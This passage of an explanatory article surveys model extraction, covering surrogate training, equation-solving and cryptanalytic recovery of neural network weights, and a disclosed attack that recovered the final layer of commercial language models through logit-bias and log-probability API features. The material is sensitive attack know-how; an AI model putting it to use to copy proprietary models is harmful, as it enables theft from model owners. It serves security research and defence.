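# Copying a machine learning model through black-box queries, with and without generative adversarial networks

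## What a black-box model reveals and what it means to copy it

In model extraction, also called model stealing, someone copies a machine learning model that they can use but cannot look inside. Companies often keep a trained model on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that accepts an input from a customer's program and returns an answer. Security researchers call such a model a black box, as opposed to a white box, whose internal numbers the user can download and inspect. Each answer reveals a little about how the model behaves, and someone who collects enough answers can often build a second model that behaves much like it. The model under attack is the target model, and the attacker's copy is the surrogate, which papers also call a substitute, clone, student or knockoff.

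The idea is older than commercial prediction services. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, showed how a spammer could work out the weights of a simple spam filter by sending it test messages and noting which ones it flagged. Their spammer only needed a message that would get through, and the aim was "not to perfectly model the classifier". Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, did aim to copy the model itself. They extracted models that they had set up on the cloud services of Amazon and BigML, and their copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, counted 97 papers proposing ways to copy a model's behaviour, 47 of them aimed at image classifiers.

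### From an input to an answer

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and truck, gives a photograph logits of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for truck. The predicted label is cat. If someone altered the photograph until cat and dog tied for the highest score, it would lie on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the label switches from one class to another.

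How much of this computation reaches the customer depends on the API. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, list five levels of disclosure:

- the top label alone
- the top label with its score
- the scores of the few likeliest classes
- the scores of all classes
- the raw logits

A hard label is just the word "cat", which reveals only that the cat logit is the largest. A soft label is the full set of probabilities, which reveals every difference between logits. For example, the logarithm of 0.665/0.245 is 1, the gap between the cat and dog logits. A soft label hides only the logits' common level, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 would have produced the same three probabilities. It also hints at where the boundaries between classes are. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) points out that high probabilities for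 several classes suggest that the image is close to a boundary between them.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision confidence values by default in 2016. Some APIs add an explanation, such as a map of the image regions that most influenced the prediction. The provider computes these maps from the model's internal gradients, so they leak a different kind of information. Language models return text, and copying them has its own methods and commercial history.

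### Accuracy, fidelity and equivalence

A copy of a model can be good in several senses. Jagielski and colleagues proposed a taxonomy of these, which *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) adopts almost unchanged. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which a model gives the true label. Fidelity is the share on which the surrogate and the target give the same label, right or wrong. Functional equivalence requires the two models to agree on every possible input.

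An invented test with ten pictures shows how the first two come apart.

| Input | True label | Target | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| 2 | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| 3 | cat | dog | cat | dog |
| 4 | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| 5 | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| 6 | dog | dog | cat | dog |
| 7 | dog | cat | dog | cat |
| 8 | truck | truck | truck | truck |
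| 9 | truck | truck | truck | cat |
| 10 | truck | truck | truck | truck |
| **Accuracy** | | 8/10 | 9/10 | 7/10 |
| **Fidelity** | | | 7/10 | 9/10 |

Surrogate A avoids both of the target's mistakes but makes one of its own, so it is more accurate than the target but a rather poor copy of it. Surrogate B repeats both mistakes and adds a third. The accuracies of two models give only a range for fidelity. If one model is right on 80% of inputs and the other on 90%, they may agree on anywhere from 70% to 90% of inputs.

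Normalised accuracy is the surrogate's accuracy divided by the target's, which gives 112.5% for A and 87.5% for B. It makes results on different targets comparable, because a surrogate with 80% accuracy is a strong copy of an 82% target and a weak copy of a 99% one. But a value near or above 100% does not mean the two models make the same errors.

The same thing happens with real networks. In *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025), Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber trained a surrogate on a target's hard labels for 45,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The target was 93.61% accurate and the surrogate 96.67%, a normalised accuracy of about 103%, yet fidelity was only 93.50%. The surrogate reproduced 98.44% of the target's correct answers but only 21.13% of its errors. It started from weights already trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, while the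 target was trained from scratch, which probably explains why the surrogate was more accurate. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber conclude that the target's accuracy limits the fidelity a surrogate can reach. Their tables contain a small exception (a fidelity of 91.95% against a target with 91.76% accuracy), so this is better read as a strong tendency than as a bound.

Whether accuracy or fidelity matters more depends on what the copy is for. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants a working model without paying for it and benefits if the surrogate corrects the target's mistakes, so accuracy matters more. An attacker on reconnaissance wants a private stand-in on which to prepare a further attack, for example by crafting adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Those examples are useful only if they also fool the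 target, a tendency known as transferability, so fidelity matters more. Tramèr and colleagues had already given examples of both motives: avoiding per-query charges, learning about confidential training data, and evading a model that detects spam, malware or fraud.

Functional equivalence is the hardest of the goals, but achieving it does not require recovering the original weights. Consider a network with ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling one neuron's bias and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights does not change the network's output for any input. Reordering the neurons in a layer has no effect either. Many different sets of weights therefore behave identically. An attacker can at best find one of these sets, and no number of queries can show whether it is the original.

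Sometimes even that takes too many queries. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks, 3k neurons wide, that take on the order of p^k queries to extract, where p is the number of values an input feature can have. The networks output zero for almost every input, so the attacker has to find by chance the tiny region where they don't. With ordinary 8-bit pixels, p is 256, and a network of thirty neurons requires roughly 10^24 queries. These are deliberate worst cases, but an attacker can recover the weights of small, ordinary networks by solving for them from the answers.

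Surrogates that learn from examples face a milder limit. In one experiment the same team gave the attacker every advantage, including the target's training set of clothing pictures, and repeated the training with different random seeds. Fidelity was 93.4% on ordinary test pictures, 67.1% on adversarial examples and 60.2% on random noise. Fixing the seeds to match the target's raised the figure for ordinary pictures only to 93.7%. A fidelity figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which inputs were used to measure it. Fidelity can also be higher for other models. Oliynyk and colleagues later reached 96.84% on CIFAR-10, using pretrained networks for both the target and the surrogate.

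Each of these results requires queries to the model. The query budget is the number of inputs the attacker can send, whether the limit comes from money, patience or a daily cap. Google's minimum charge in 2016 was $0.50 per thousand queries. At that rate, 45,000 queries would have cost $22.50 and a million would have cost $500. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2023), by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, gives the example of a service that allows a thousand free queries a day, where an attack that needs three thousand takes three days.

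### Distillation with and without permission

Training one model on another's outputs began as a way to save money on one's own models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to compress a large network, or an average of many networks, into one small enough to serve to many users. They called this distillation. The engineer runs the large network (the teacher) on a set of inputs, records its probabilities, and trains the small network (the student) to produce similar ones.

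The ratios between the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong classes show how it generalises, and a hard label discards them. "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" gives the example of a network that will hardly ever call a picture of a BMW a garbage truck, but gives that answer a far higher probability than "carrot". Since a confident teacher gives most wrong classes probabilities close to zero, the engineer divides all logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 2, the photograph of the cat gets probabilities of 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186 instead of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the smaller values have more influence on training.

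On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the teacher made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller network trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the same small network was also trained to match the teacher's soft labels, it made 74. Some of that gain may have come from the ordinary training having no protection against overfitting. A second test gives stronger evidence that the soft labels helped. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training pictures, and the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected a single bias value, which they tuned on that same test set. The student had learned much of what a 3 looks like from the teacher's soft labels for the other digits. This should concern an owner who sells soft labels, because a customer can use them to learn about classes they have no examples of.

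A company that distils its own model usually has the original training data, knows the architecture, and can read the logits and gradients directly. An attacker has none of these and works from whatever the API returns. Oliynyk and colleagues note that this limits the attacker to distillation methods that use only the teacher's outputs and train the student after the teacher is finished. The attacker can still apply a temperature, at least where the API gives full soft labels, by raising each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescaling the results to sum to one. Jagielski and colleagues did this in their attack with a temperature of 1.5.

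### What the attacker starts with

An attacker can copy the simplest models by sending random numbers, because each answer supplies an equation in the unknown weights. A surrogate that learns from examples needs inputs that draw informative answers from the target, and attacks differ mainly in where these inputs come from. In some papers, the attacker has original data, drawn from the same source as the target's training set. In others, the attacker has proxy data, which are real examples that resemble the training data, or real data unrelated to the task, such as holiday photographs sent to a classifier of skin lesions. In data-free extraction, the attacker has no real examples of the task and must generate every input.

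The pictures an attacker starts with make a large difference. Oliynyk and colleagues held the target, the surrogate's architecture and the budget of 45,000 hard-label queries fixed and changed only the pictures. Fidelity was 93.40% with original data, 89.64% with proxy data and 77.28% with artificial pictures from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. Stable Diffusion itself learned from real photographs, so "data-free" describes only what the attacker holds. An attacker who checked the last surrogate on artificial pictures set aside for that purpose would have badly overestimated its fidelity, measuring 92.94%.

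Attackers may also know the target's architecture, or start from a public pretrained network whose training data overlap with the target's. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* finds that only a small fraction of the attacks on image classifiers can be compared fairly with one another, because published experiments combine these assumptions in so many ways. If an attack achieves high fidelity using the original training set and soft labels, the model's owner can infer little about how well an outsider with neither could copy the model.

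### Generative adversarial networks

Much extraction research makes its inputs with ideas borrowed from the generative adversarial network (GAN), which *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced as a way to produce realistic data, not to copy models. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator G turns random noise z into an artificial input G(z), and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an input x came from the real data. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

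Both networks train on a single quantity:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here E is an average over real inputs in the first term and over noise in the second. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to increase V, which means high values of D for real inputs and low values for generated ones. It adjusts the generator's weights to decrease V. This is called a minimax game because the two networks have opposite objectives. In practice, the program repeatedly draws a batch of noise and a batch of real examples, updates the discriminator, then draws fresh noise and updates the generator.

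For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data and p_g are the densities of real and generated inputs at x. If the generator matches the real data exactly, this equals 1/2 everywhere, and the discriminator can do no better than chance. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the game's only optimum. The proof that training reaches it assumes, as the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs notes, that each side can update its function directly. Real training adjusts the weights of networks instead, so the proof does not apply.

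GAN training can fail in several ways, one of which Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) traced to geometry in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*. Real photographs fill only a thin sheet in the space of possible pixel values, the generator's outputs fill another, and the two rarely coincide. A discriminator can therefore separate them perfectly, but its output is then constant on each sheet, so the generator gets no gradient to learn from. When Arjovsky and Bottou froze a partly trained generator and trained a new discriminator against it, the discriminator sometimes reached full accuracy in fewer than 50 steps. The original GAN paper had proposed addressing weak early gradients by having the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead, but they found that this made the updates unstable.

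Another failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs Survey)* (2020) gives the example of a GAN trained on handwritten digits, which may never draw some of the digits. An attacker using such a generator would send queries that leave whole classes of the target model unexplored.

Researchers now dispute how far these troubles are inherent to GANs. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual tricks with a regularised loss and proves that it converges locally, meaning that training settles if it starts near a solution. Its simplified network surpassed StyleGAN2, an established GAN, on four image datasets. All of that work needs real images for the discriminator to compare against, so an attacker who has none cannot train a GAN in its original form. Data-free methods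 keep the generator but replace the discriminator with the disagreement between surrogate and target.

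## Solving for a model's parameters from its answers

With the simplest models, an attacker can treat the API's answers as equations in the unknown weights and solve them. The solution reproduces the target's function up to rounding error, and the attacker needs no training examples. Researchers first used the method on models with a few dozen weights. Cryptographers have since extended it to neural networks with about a million, and in 2024 a team used a related technique on OpenAI's commercial language models.

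### Logistic regression and small networks

Logistic regression is a classifier for two classes. It multiplies each of an input's d features by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b (the bias), and converts the total into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here w·x stands for the sum of the products. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The attacker can compute the left side from a soft label and knows the x on the right, so each answer gives a linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. There are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough if no equation follows from the others.

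Suppose a model has two features. The attacker sends (0, 0) and receives p = 0.269. Since ln(0.269/0.731) is −1 and both features are zero, b = −1. The input (1, 0) returns 0.731, whose log ratio is 1, so w₁ − 1 = 1 and w₁ = 2. The input (0, 1) returns 0.018, whose log ratio is −4, so w₂ − 1 = −4 and w₂ = −3. The attacker can now calculate the model's answer to any other input without querying it. For (1, 1), the total is 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, which gives a probability of 0.119.

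Tramèr and colleagues solved for the parameters of logistic regressions trained on a range of public data sets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than 10⁻⁹. At Google's prices, each copy would have cost under ten cents. The number of queries depends only on the number of features, so training on more records doesn't make a model harder to copy.

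With more than two classes, each answer supplies one equation per class. Tramèr and colleagues solved these equations numerically, adjusting a set of guessed weights until the predicted probabilities matched the answers. For a five-class model with 530 unknowns, 530 queries gave a copy that agreed with the target on every test input, and half as many gave 99.96% agreement. The same procedure was less accurate on a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons and 2,225 unknowns, where one query per unknown gave 98.68% agreement and five per unknown gave 99.96%. With a neural network, the search can settle on weights that fit the answers only approximately, a problem that plain logistic regression doesn't have. The search is also nearly the same computation as training a surrogate.

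Commercial services complicated this by transforming the inputs before passing them to the model. Amazon split each numeric feature into bins and gave each bin its own weight. Tramèr and colleagues located the edges of the bins by changing one feature at a time until the answer jumped. Amazon also treated omitted features as zero, so they could send queries with only one feature filled in and get equations with one unknown. Copying a model that predicted people's income took 1,485 queries and two and a half minutes, and cost $0.15.

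### Decision trees

A decision tree sends an input through a series of tests, such as whether a number exceeds 40, until the input reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. All inputs that reach the same leaf get the same label and confidence, so there is no smooth formula to invert. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that a confidence value with enough digits is probably different for each leaf, so the attacker can use it as a tag for the path that an input took.

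Their path-finding attack starts from a random input and records its tag. The attacker then changes one feature at a time. For a numeric feature, the attacker tries values across its range and, where the tag changes, repeatedly halves the interval to locate the threshold. For a categorical feature, the attacker tries each category. In the paper's example, an input with size 50 and colour red shares its leaf only with red inputs of sizes between 40 and 60. Any changed input that reached a different leaf becomes a new starting point, and the search ends when no unexplored leaves remain.

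BigML made this easier by accepting incomplete inputs. If a query lacked the feature that a test needed, the service returned the value stored at that point in the tree. An attacker could therefore send an empty query to reach the first test, fill in features one at a time to find the one it used, and work downwards. For a tree with 318 leaves, this top-down search cut the queries needed from 101,057 to 29,609. It was also more accurate on a tree where many leaves shared tags, with 193 leaves but only 28 distinct tags. Its copy agreed with the original on 100% of test inputs, compared with 92.45% for the basic search. Against BigML's live service, the top-down search copied a 26-leaf credit model in 1,150 queries and about ten minutes, most of it spent waiting for replies.

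### Linear models that return only labels

Neither attack works if the service returns only a label. For a linear classifier with two classes, however, the line search that Lowd and Meek used on spam filters still recovers nearly all of the model. The attacker takes one input from each side of the decision boundary and tests the midpoint between them. The label shows which half contains the boundary, and repeating the step on that half locates the boundary more precisely.

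Suppose the two-feature model above returned only "yes" when 2x₁ − 3x₂ − 1 is positive and "no" otherwise. The label changes between (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the search converges on (0.5, 0). Along the second axis it converges on (0, −1/3). At both of these boundary points w·x + b is zero, so w₁ = −2b and w₂ = 3b. The label at (0, 0) is "no", so b is negative. The attacker therefore knows that the weights and bias are 2, −3 and −1 times some positive number. The attacker cannot find that number from labels, because doubling all three values changes no label, but the copy doesn't need it to classify every input correctly.

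In the experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, this attack took about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, around fifty times as many as solving equations from probabilities. It needs more queries because a two-class label carries only one bit, and each weight takes many bits to specify. The attack also requires direct control over the model's input features, so it fails if the service converts categories into numbers before applying the model.

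### Where a ReLU network bends

A neural network with ReLU units alternates linear layers with a non-linear step in which each unit is either on (its value is positive) or off. As long as no unit switches, the network is a chain of linear functions, so it is linear too. The network as a whole is piecewise linear. Its input space is divided into a huge number of flat-sided cells, each with its own linear formula, and the formulas give the same values where the cells meet. If the attacker moves an input along a straight line and plots one of the logits, the graph consists of straight pieces joined at kinks.

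Each kink marks a critical point, an input at which one neuron's value is zero before the ReLU. Every other neuron contributes the same slope on both sides of this point, so the change in slope comes from that neuron alone. This lets an attacker isolate the neuron inside a large network.

For example, a network with one hidden layer might contain a neuron that computes ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂ − 1), whose output the next layer multiplies by 4. At the input (0.5, 0), the neuron switches between off and on. Moving through that point along the first feature changes the slope of the network's output by 2 × 4 = 8, and moving along the second changes it by 3 × 4 = 12. The attacker sees only 8 and 12, but their ratio shows that the second weight is 1.5 times as large as the first in absolute value. To find out whether the weights have the same sign, the attacker moves along both features at once. The slope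 changes by 4 rather than the 20 that equal signs would give, so the signs differ. If the attacker sets the first weight to 1, the second is −1.5, and the bias must be −0.5 to make the neuron's value zero at (0.5, 0). These are half the true values, but doubling the outgoing weight to 8 gives the same output.

The attacker can estimate a slope from the answers to two nearby inputs. To find a kink, it compares the slopes at two points on a random line. If the slopes differ, at least one neuron switches between those points. If only one does, the attacker can locate the kink by extending the two straight pieces until they meet, then confirm the position with another query.

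Jagielski and colleagues solved for the parameters of networks with one hidden layer. Their copy agreed with the target on all test samples and on the adversarial examples they tried. None of the surrogates they trained agreed this closely, because training is partly random.

### Recovering the layers in turn

Deeper networks are harder because a kink may come from any layer. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, approached them as cryptographers approach a block cipher, a standard kind of encryption that also alternates secret linear steps with public non-linear ones. An analyst who can choose the inputs to a cipher tries to undo one round at a time. Their attack does the same with layers:

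1. Collect many critical points without knowing which neurons they belong to.
2. Run the weight calculation at each one as if it belonged to the first layer. Two points from the same first-layer neuron give the same weights up to a factor, while points from deeper neurons give results that match nothing else. The repeated results are the first layer.
3. Settle the sign of each recovered neuron.
4. Compute the first layer's outputs locally, treat them as the inputs of a network with one layer fewer, and start again.

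From the second layer on, the attacker cannot set each of a layer's inputs separately. For any query, about half the neurons in the previous layer are off, so the weights attached to them have no effect on the answer. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov therefore combine partial solutions from several critical points of the same neuron until they cover every weight.

Rounding errors also grow from layer to layer. An error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer's weights became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could make the third impossible to recover. The team added a refinement step that roughly doubles the number of correct digits in the recovered layers before the attack moves to the next one.

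The table compares their results with those of the earlier attack. A network written 784-128-1 has 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and one output. The last column gives an upper bound on the difference between the copy's raw output and the target's for any input in the tested region.

| Network | Parameters | Attack | Queries | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | Jagielski and colleagues | 300,000 | 23 |
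| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 600,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | Jagielski and colleagues | 1.2 million | 34 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

Solving for the parameters of the 784-128-1 network, a digit recogniser, took under an hour. The earlier attack's copy agreed perfectly with the original on test samples despite its large errors, because those errors were the worst case over a whole region, which is a far stricter test than a set of ordinary pictures. The networks with more than one hidden layer were small, with only a few dozen neurons.

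### The missing signs

That restriction came from the third step. The neurons ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂ − 1) and ReLU(−2x₁ + 3x₂ + 1) have the same kink, but one is on exactly where the other is off. Multiplying a neuron's weights by a positive number is harmless, but multiplying them by a negative number changes the network, so the attacker has to find out which of the two neurons is present.

The sign of a neuron's weights is easy to find in a network whose layers get narrower. The attacker constructs one input that raises the neuron's value slightly and another that lowers it, leaving the rest of the layer unchanged. The output doesn't change on the side where the neuron is off. In wider layers the attacker may not be able to do this, so Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov resorted to trying every combination of signs in the layer. That means about a million combinations for 20 neurons, but 2²⁵⁶ for 256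 neurons, which is too many for any computer to try.

Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, removed this exhaustive search. Their main technique, the neuron wiggle, starts at a critical point and nudges the input in a direction that changes the chosen neuron's value a lot and the others' only a little. It then nudges the input the opposite way. The output should change more on the side where the neuron is on. Other neurons disturb the comparison, so the attack repeats it at 200 critical points and decides statistically from the results. Two faster algebraic methods handle the first two hidden layers and the last one.

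The test network was a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and 1.25 million parameters. Applied to all eight layers, the wiggle got ten of the 2,048 signs wrong, all among the low-confidence decisions that the attack marks for rechecking. The algebraic methods recovered every sign in the layers they covered, using 257 queries per layer at the start of the network and 266 for the last hidden layer.

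The paper's headline figure of about 30 minutes on a 256-core computer is a projection from an average of 234 seconds per neuron, with all 256 neurons of a layer processed in parallel. Processing them one after another would take about 83 hours for the five middle layers alone. More importantly, the figure covers only finding the signs. The attacker must already have each neuron's weights up to a factor, which this literature calls the neuron's signature. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) reports that when *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* ran both stages together on networks of up to 100 hidden neurons, finding the signatures took most of the time.

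Signatures are also the harder part to recover in deep networks. According to *Navigating the Deep* (2025), earlier work had extracted them only from networks of at most three layers. The paper attributes this limit to systems of equations with too little information to determine the weights, and to critical points from deeper layers that the attack mistakes for points in the current one. It proposes remedies for both and shows the improvement on a fourth layer. The eight-layer result of 2023 therefore shows that signs are no longer an obstacle, but nobody had yet shown a complete extraction of such a network.

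### Networks that return only labels

All of these attacks estimate slopes from numerical outputs. If the model returns only hard labels, the attacker sees "dog" on both sides of a kink and cannot detect it. The papers up to 2023 therefore regarded label-only answers as a defence.

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can in principle recover a network's weights even when it returns only the predicted class. Within each linear cell the decision boundary is flat, and its tilt gives that cell's linear formula up to a constant factor. With the formulas of enough well-chosen cells, an attacker can work out all the weights. The method handles only networks with a single output number and two classes, and the computation grows very quickly with the network's size. The paper estimates that it takes about n × 2^(n²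 + n + k) steps for n neurons in k hidden layers. In a two-layer network the exponent is 22 for four neurons and 112 for ten. The paper's estimate of the number of queries also doubles with every added neuron, although Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues describe that number as polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues found a way to avoid the explosion. Their attack starts at a point on the decision boundary and follows the boundary until it bends. A bend can occur only where a neuron switches, so it is a critical point that the attacker can locate from labels alone. They call these bends dual points, and use them in place of ordinary kinks to recover first the signatures and then the signs. They extracted a CIFAR-10 network with 832 neurons in four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters, using an ordinary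 multi-core server with a graphics processor. They estimate that the earlier method would have needed 2²⁵⁶ steps. *Navigating the Deep* gives a limit of three layers for all previous work, which seems to conflict with this result, so it remains somewhat unclear how deep a network these attacks can extract in practice.

The attack can fail if a neuron does not affect the boundary, which its authors considered unlikely in a normally trained network. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, identified a more troublesome case, in which a single neuron that is almost always on can block the attack. The attacker hardly ever finds a point where the neuron switches, so the number of queries may no longer be polynomial. They propose recovering such neurons by using several layers together. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had found such neurons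 only in untrained, randomly initialised networks, so it is unclear how often the problem would arise against a real target.

*Normal Alignment* (2026) infers the signs from the directions perpendicular to the decision boundary at dual points, and reports recovering all of them exactly in polynomial time from labels alone.

### What the attacks assume

Returning only labels is therefore much less of a barrier than it once seemed, but the attacks still depend on other assumptions. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov assume that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any real numbers as inputs, and that the network uses ReLUs and computes in 64-bit arithmetic. Most later papers keep several of these assumptions.

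Precision is probably the most restrictive of these in practice. The attacks compare answers to inputs that differ by tiny amounts, but a service that accepts ordinary image files allows only 256 brightness levels per colour. Rounding or noise in the outputs also makes those comparisons less accurate, and many deployed networks compute with 16 bits or fewer. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), which studies how to read weights from a chip's power consumption, rejects the query-based attacks for its own targets because those are larger convolutional networks running in 16-bit arithmetic. Convolutional layers, the usual choice for images, apply the same small set of weights at every position. In theory they are a special case of the fully connected layers that the attacks handle, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues say their method works on convolutional layers unchanged. But their experiments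 used fully connected networks, and their CIFAR-10 target was unlikely to be worth copying, since it classified only 52.49% of test pictures correctly when the best models reached 99.5%.

Researchers are now trying to remove the remaining assumptions. At the CRYPTO conference in August 2026, Asselineau and colleagues presented an extraction method for networks with non-linear activations. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses networks whose architecture the attacker does not know, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses the same problem for convolutional networks.

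An older and simpler way to deal with an unknown model type is what Tramèr and colleagues call extract-and-test. The attacker guesses the type, runs the matching attack, and checks the copy against answers held back from it. If the agreement is poor, the guess was wrong, and the attacker can try another on the same answers without new queries. Tramèr and colleagues used this method to infer that Amazon trained a single joint model for all classes, while BigML trained a separate one for each class and combined the results. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, by Oh and colleagues, addresses the problem for neural networks. The goal is to infer general choices, such as whether a network contains convolutions or how its owner trained it, which can then guide the choice of a surrogate.

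### The last layer of a language model

Large language models violate nearly every assumption of the ReLU attacks. Their inputs are tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't be changed by tiny amounts. They also contain components the attacks cannot handle, are orders of magnitude larger, and have APIs that return numbers of limited precision. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, therefore started from the model's output instead of its input and recovered only the last layer.

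A language model condenses its prompt into a list of h numbers, where h is perhaps a few thousand. Its last layer multiplies this list by a fixed matrix W, which has h columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary, to produce a logit for every token. The vocabulary is much larger than h and may have 100,000 tokens.

Consider a toy model with hidden width h = 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens. Each answer is a list of five logits, and it is always a weighted sum of the two columns of W. Once the attacker has two linearly independent answers, every further answer is a weighted sum of those two. In a real model, the same holds after h independent answers. An attacker can therefore find h by collecting more than h answers and counting how many are linearly independent.

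Because of rounding, the surplus answers are never perfectly redundant. The attack therefore uses singular value decomposition, which ranks the independent directions in a table of numbers by size, and looks for a sudden drop in those sizes. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. On LLaMA-65B it came at 8,192, the model's actual width. On the small version of GPT-2 it came at 757, although the documented width is 768, and the model turned out to use only 757 dimensions.

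The same calculation yields the matrix W, but multiplied by an unknown h-by-h matrix. This unknown matrix can't be determined from the logits, because a change to W can be offset by a change to the short list of numbers. The ambiguity is larger than the harmless rescaling of ReLU neurons. After the best possible alignment, the recovered weights of OpenAI's models differed from the true ones by less than 0.0007 on average, while random weights in the open test models were off by about 0.02.

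No commercial API returned full lists of logits. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to chosen tokens. A large bias moved any token into the top five, so the API returned its log-probability. Since log-probabilities preserve the differences between logits, the attacker could keep one token as a reference, subtract the known bias and learn four logits per query. Recovering W takes more queries than finding the width because it requires logits for the whole vocabulary for each prompt, rather than only slightly more than h.

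With OpenAI's permission, the team tested five of its models that were available on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

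OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. It asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models, and they deleted the data afterwards.

The stolen layer has modest practical value. Its width is a clue to the model's total size, which providers had kept secret, but one layer does not make a working copy. The researchers see no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer before it, because the computation there is no longer linear. Still, these were the first exact parameters anyone had extracted from a commercial language model, and two convenience features made the extraction possible.

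Google's PaLM-2 was vulnerable to the same attack. After the researchers disclosed it privately, both companies changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive, using measures like those the paper proposes. One is to refuse requests that combine a token bias with log-probabilities, since having both makes the attack about ten times cheaper. Another is to replace the bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which keeps some of its uses and stops the attack. Hiding only the log-probabilities would not have been enough, because the researchers could still reconstruct logits by adjusting the biases until a different token scored highest, at fewer than four queries per logit.

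## Training a surrogate on the target's answers to real inputs

An attacker copying an ordinary image classifier usually trains a surrogate, because solving for a model's weights works only when the model is small or simple, or when its answers are unusually precise. Training a surrogate doesn't require knowing the target's architecture or using high-precision arithmetic, and it works on any model whose behaviour another model can learn from examples. The copy is only approximate, and its quality depends heavily on the inputs the attacker sends.

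### The training loop

The attack is ordinary supervised learning, except that the target supplies the labels:

1. Choose a set of inputs.
2. Send each input to the target and store the answer with it.
3. Train the surrogate to reproduce the stored answers.
4. Choose more inputs, often with the surrogate's help, and return to step 2 until the query budget runs out.

Simpler attacks stop after step 3. Only step 2 requires queries, so an attacker with 100,000 stored answers can train on them a hundred times, try several architectures and start again with other settings without contacting the target. Attackers also commonly hold back some of the answers to check which surrogate agrees best with the target.

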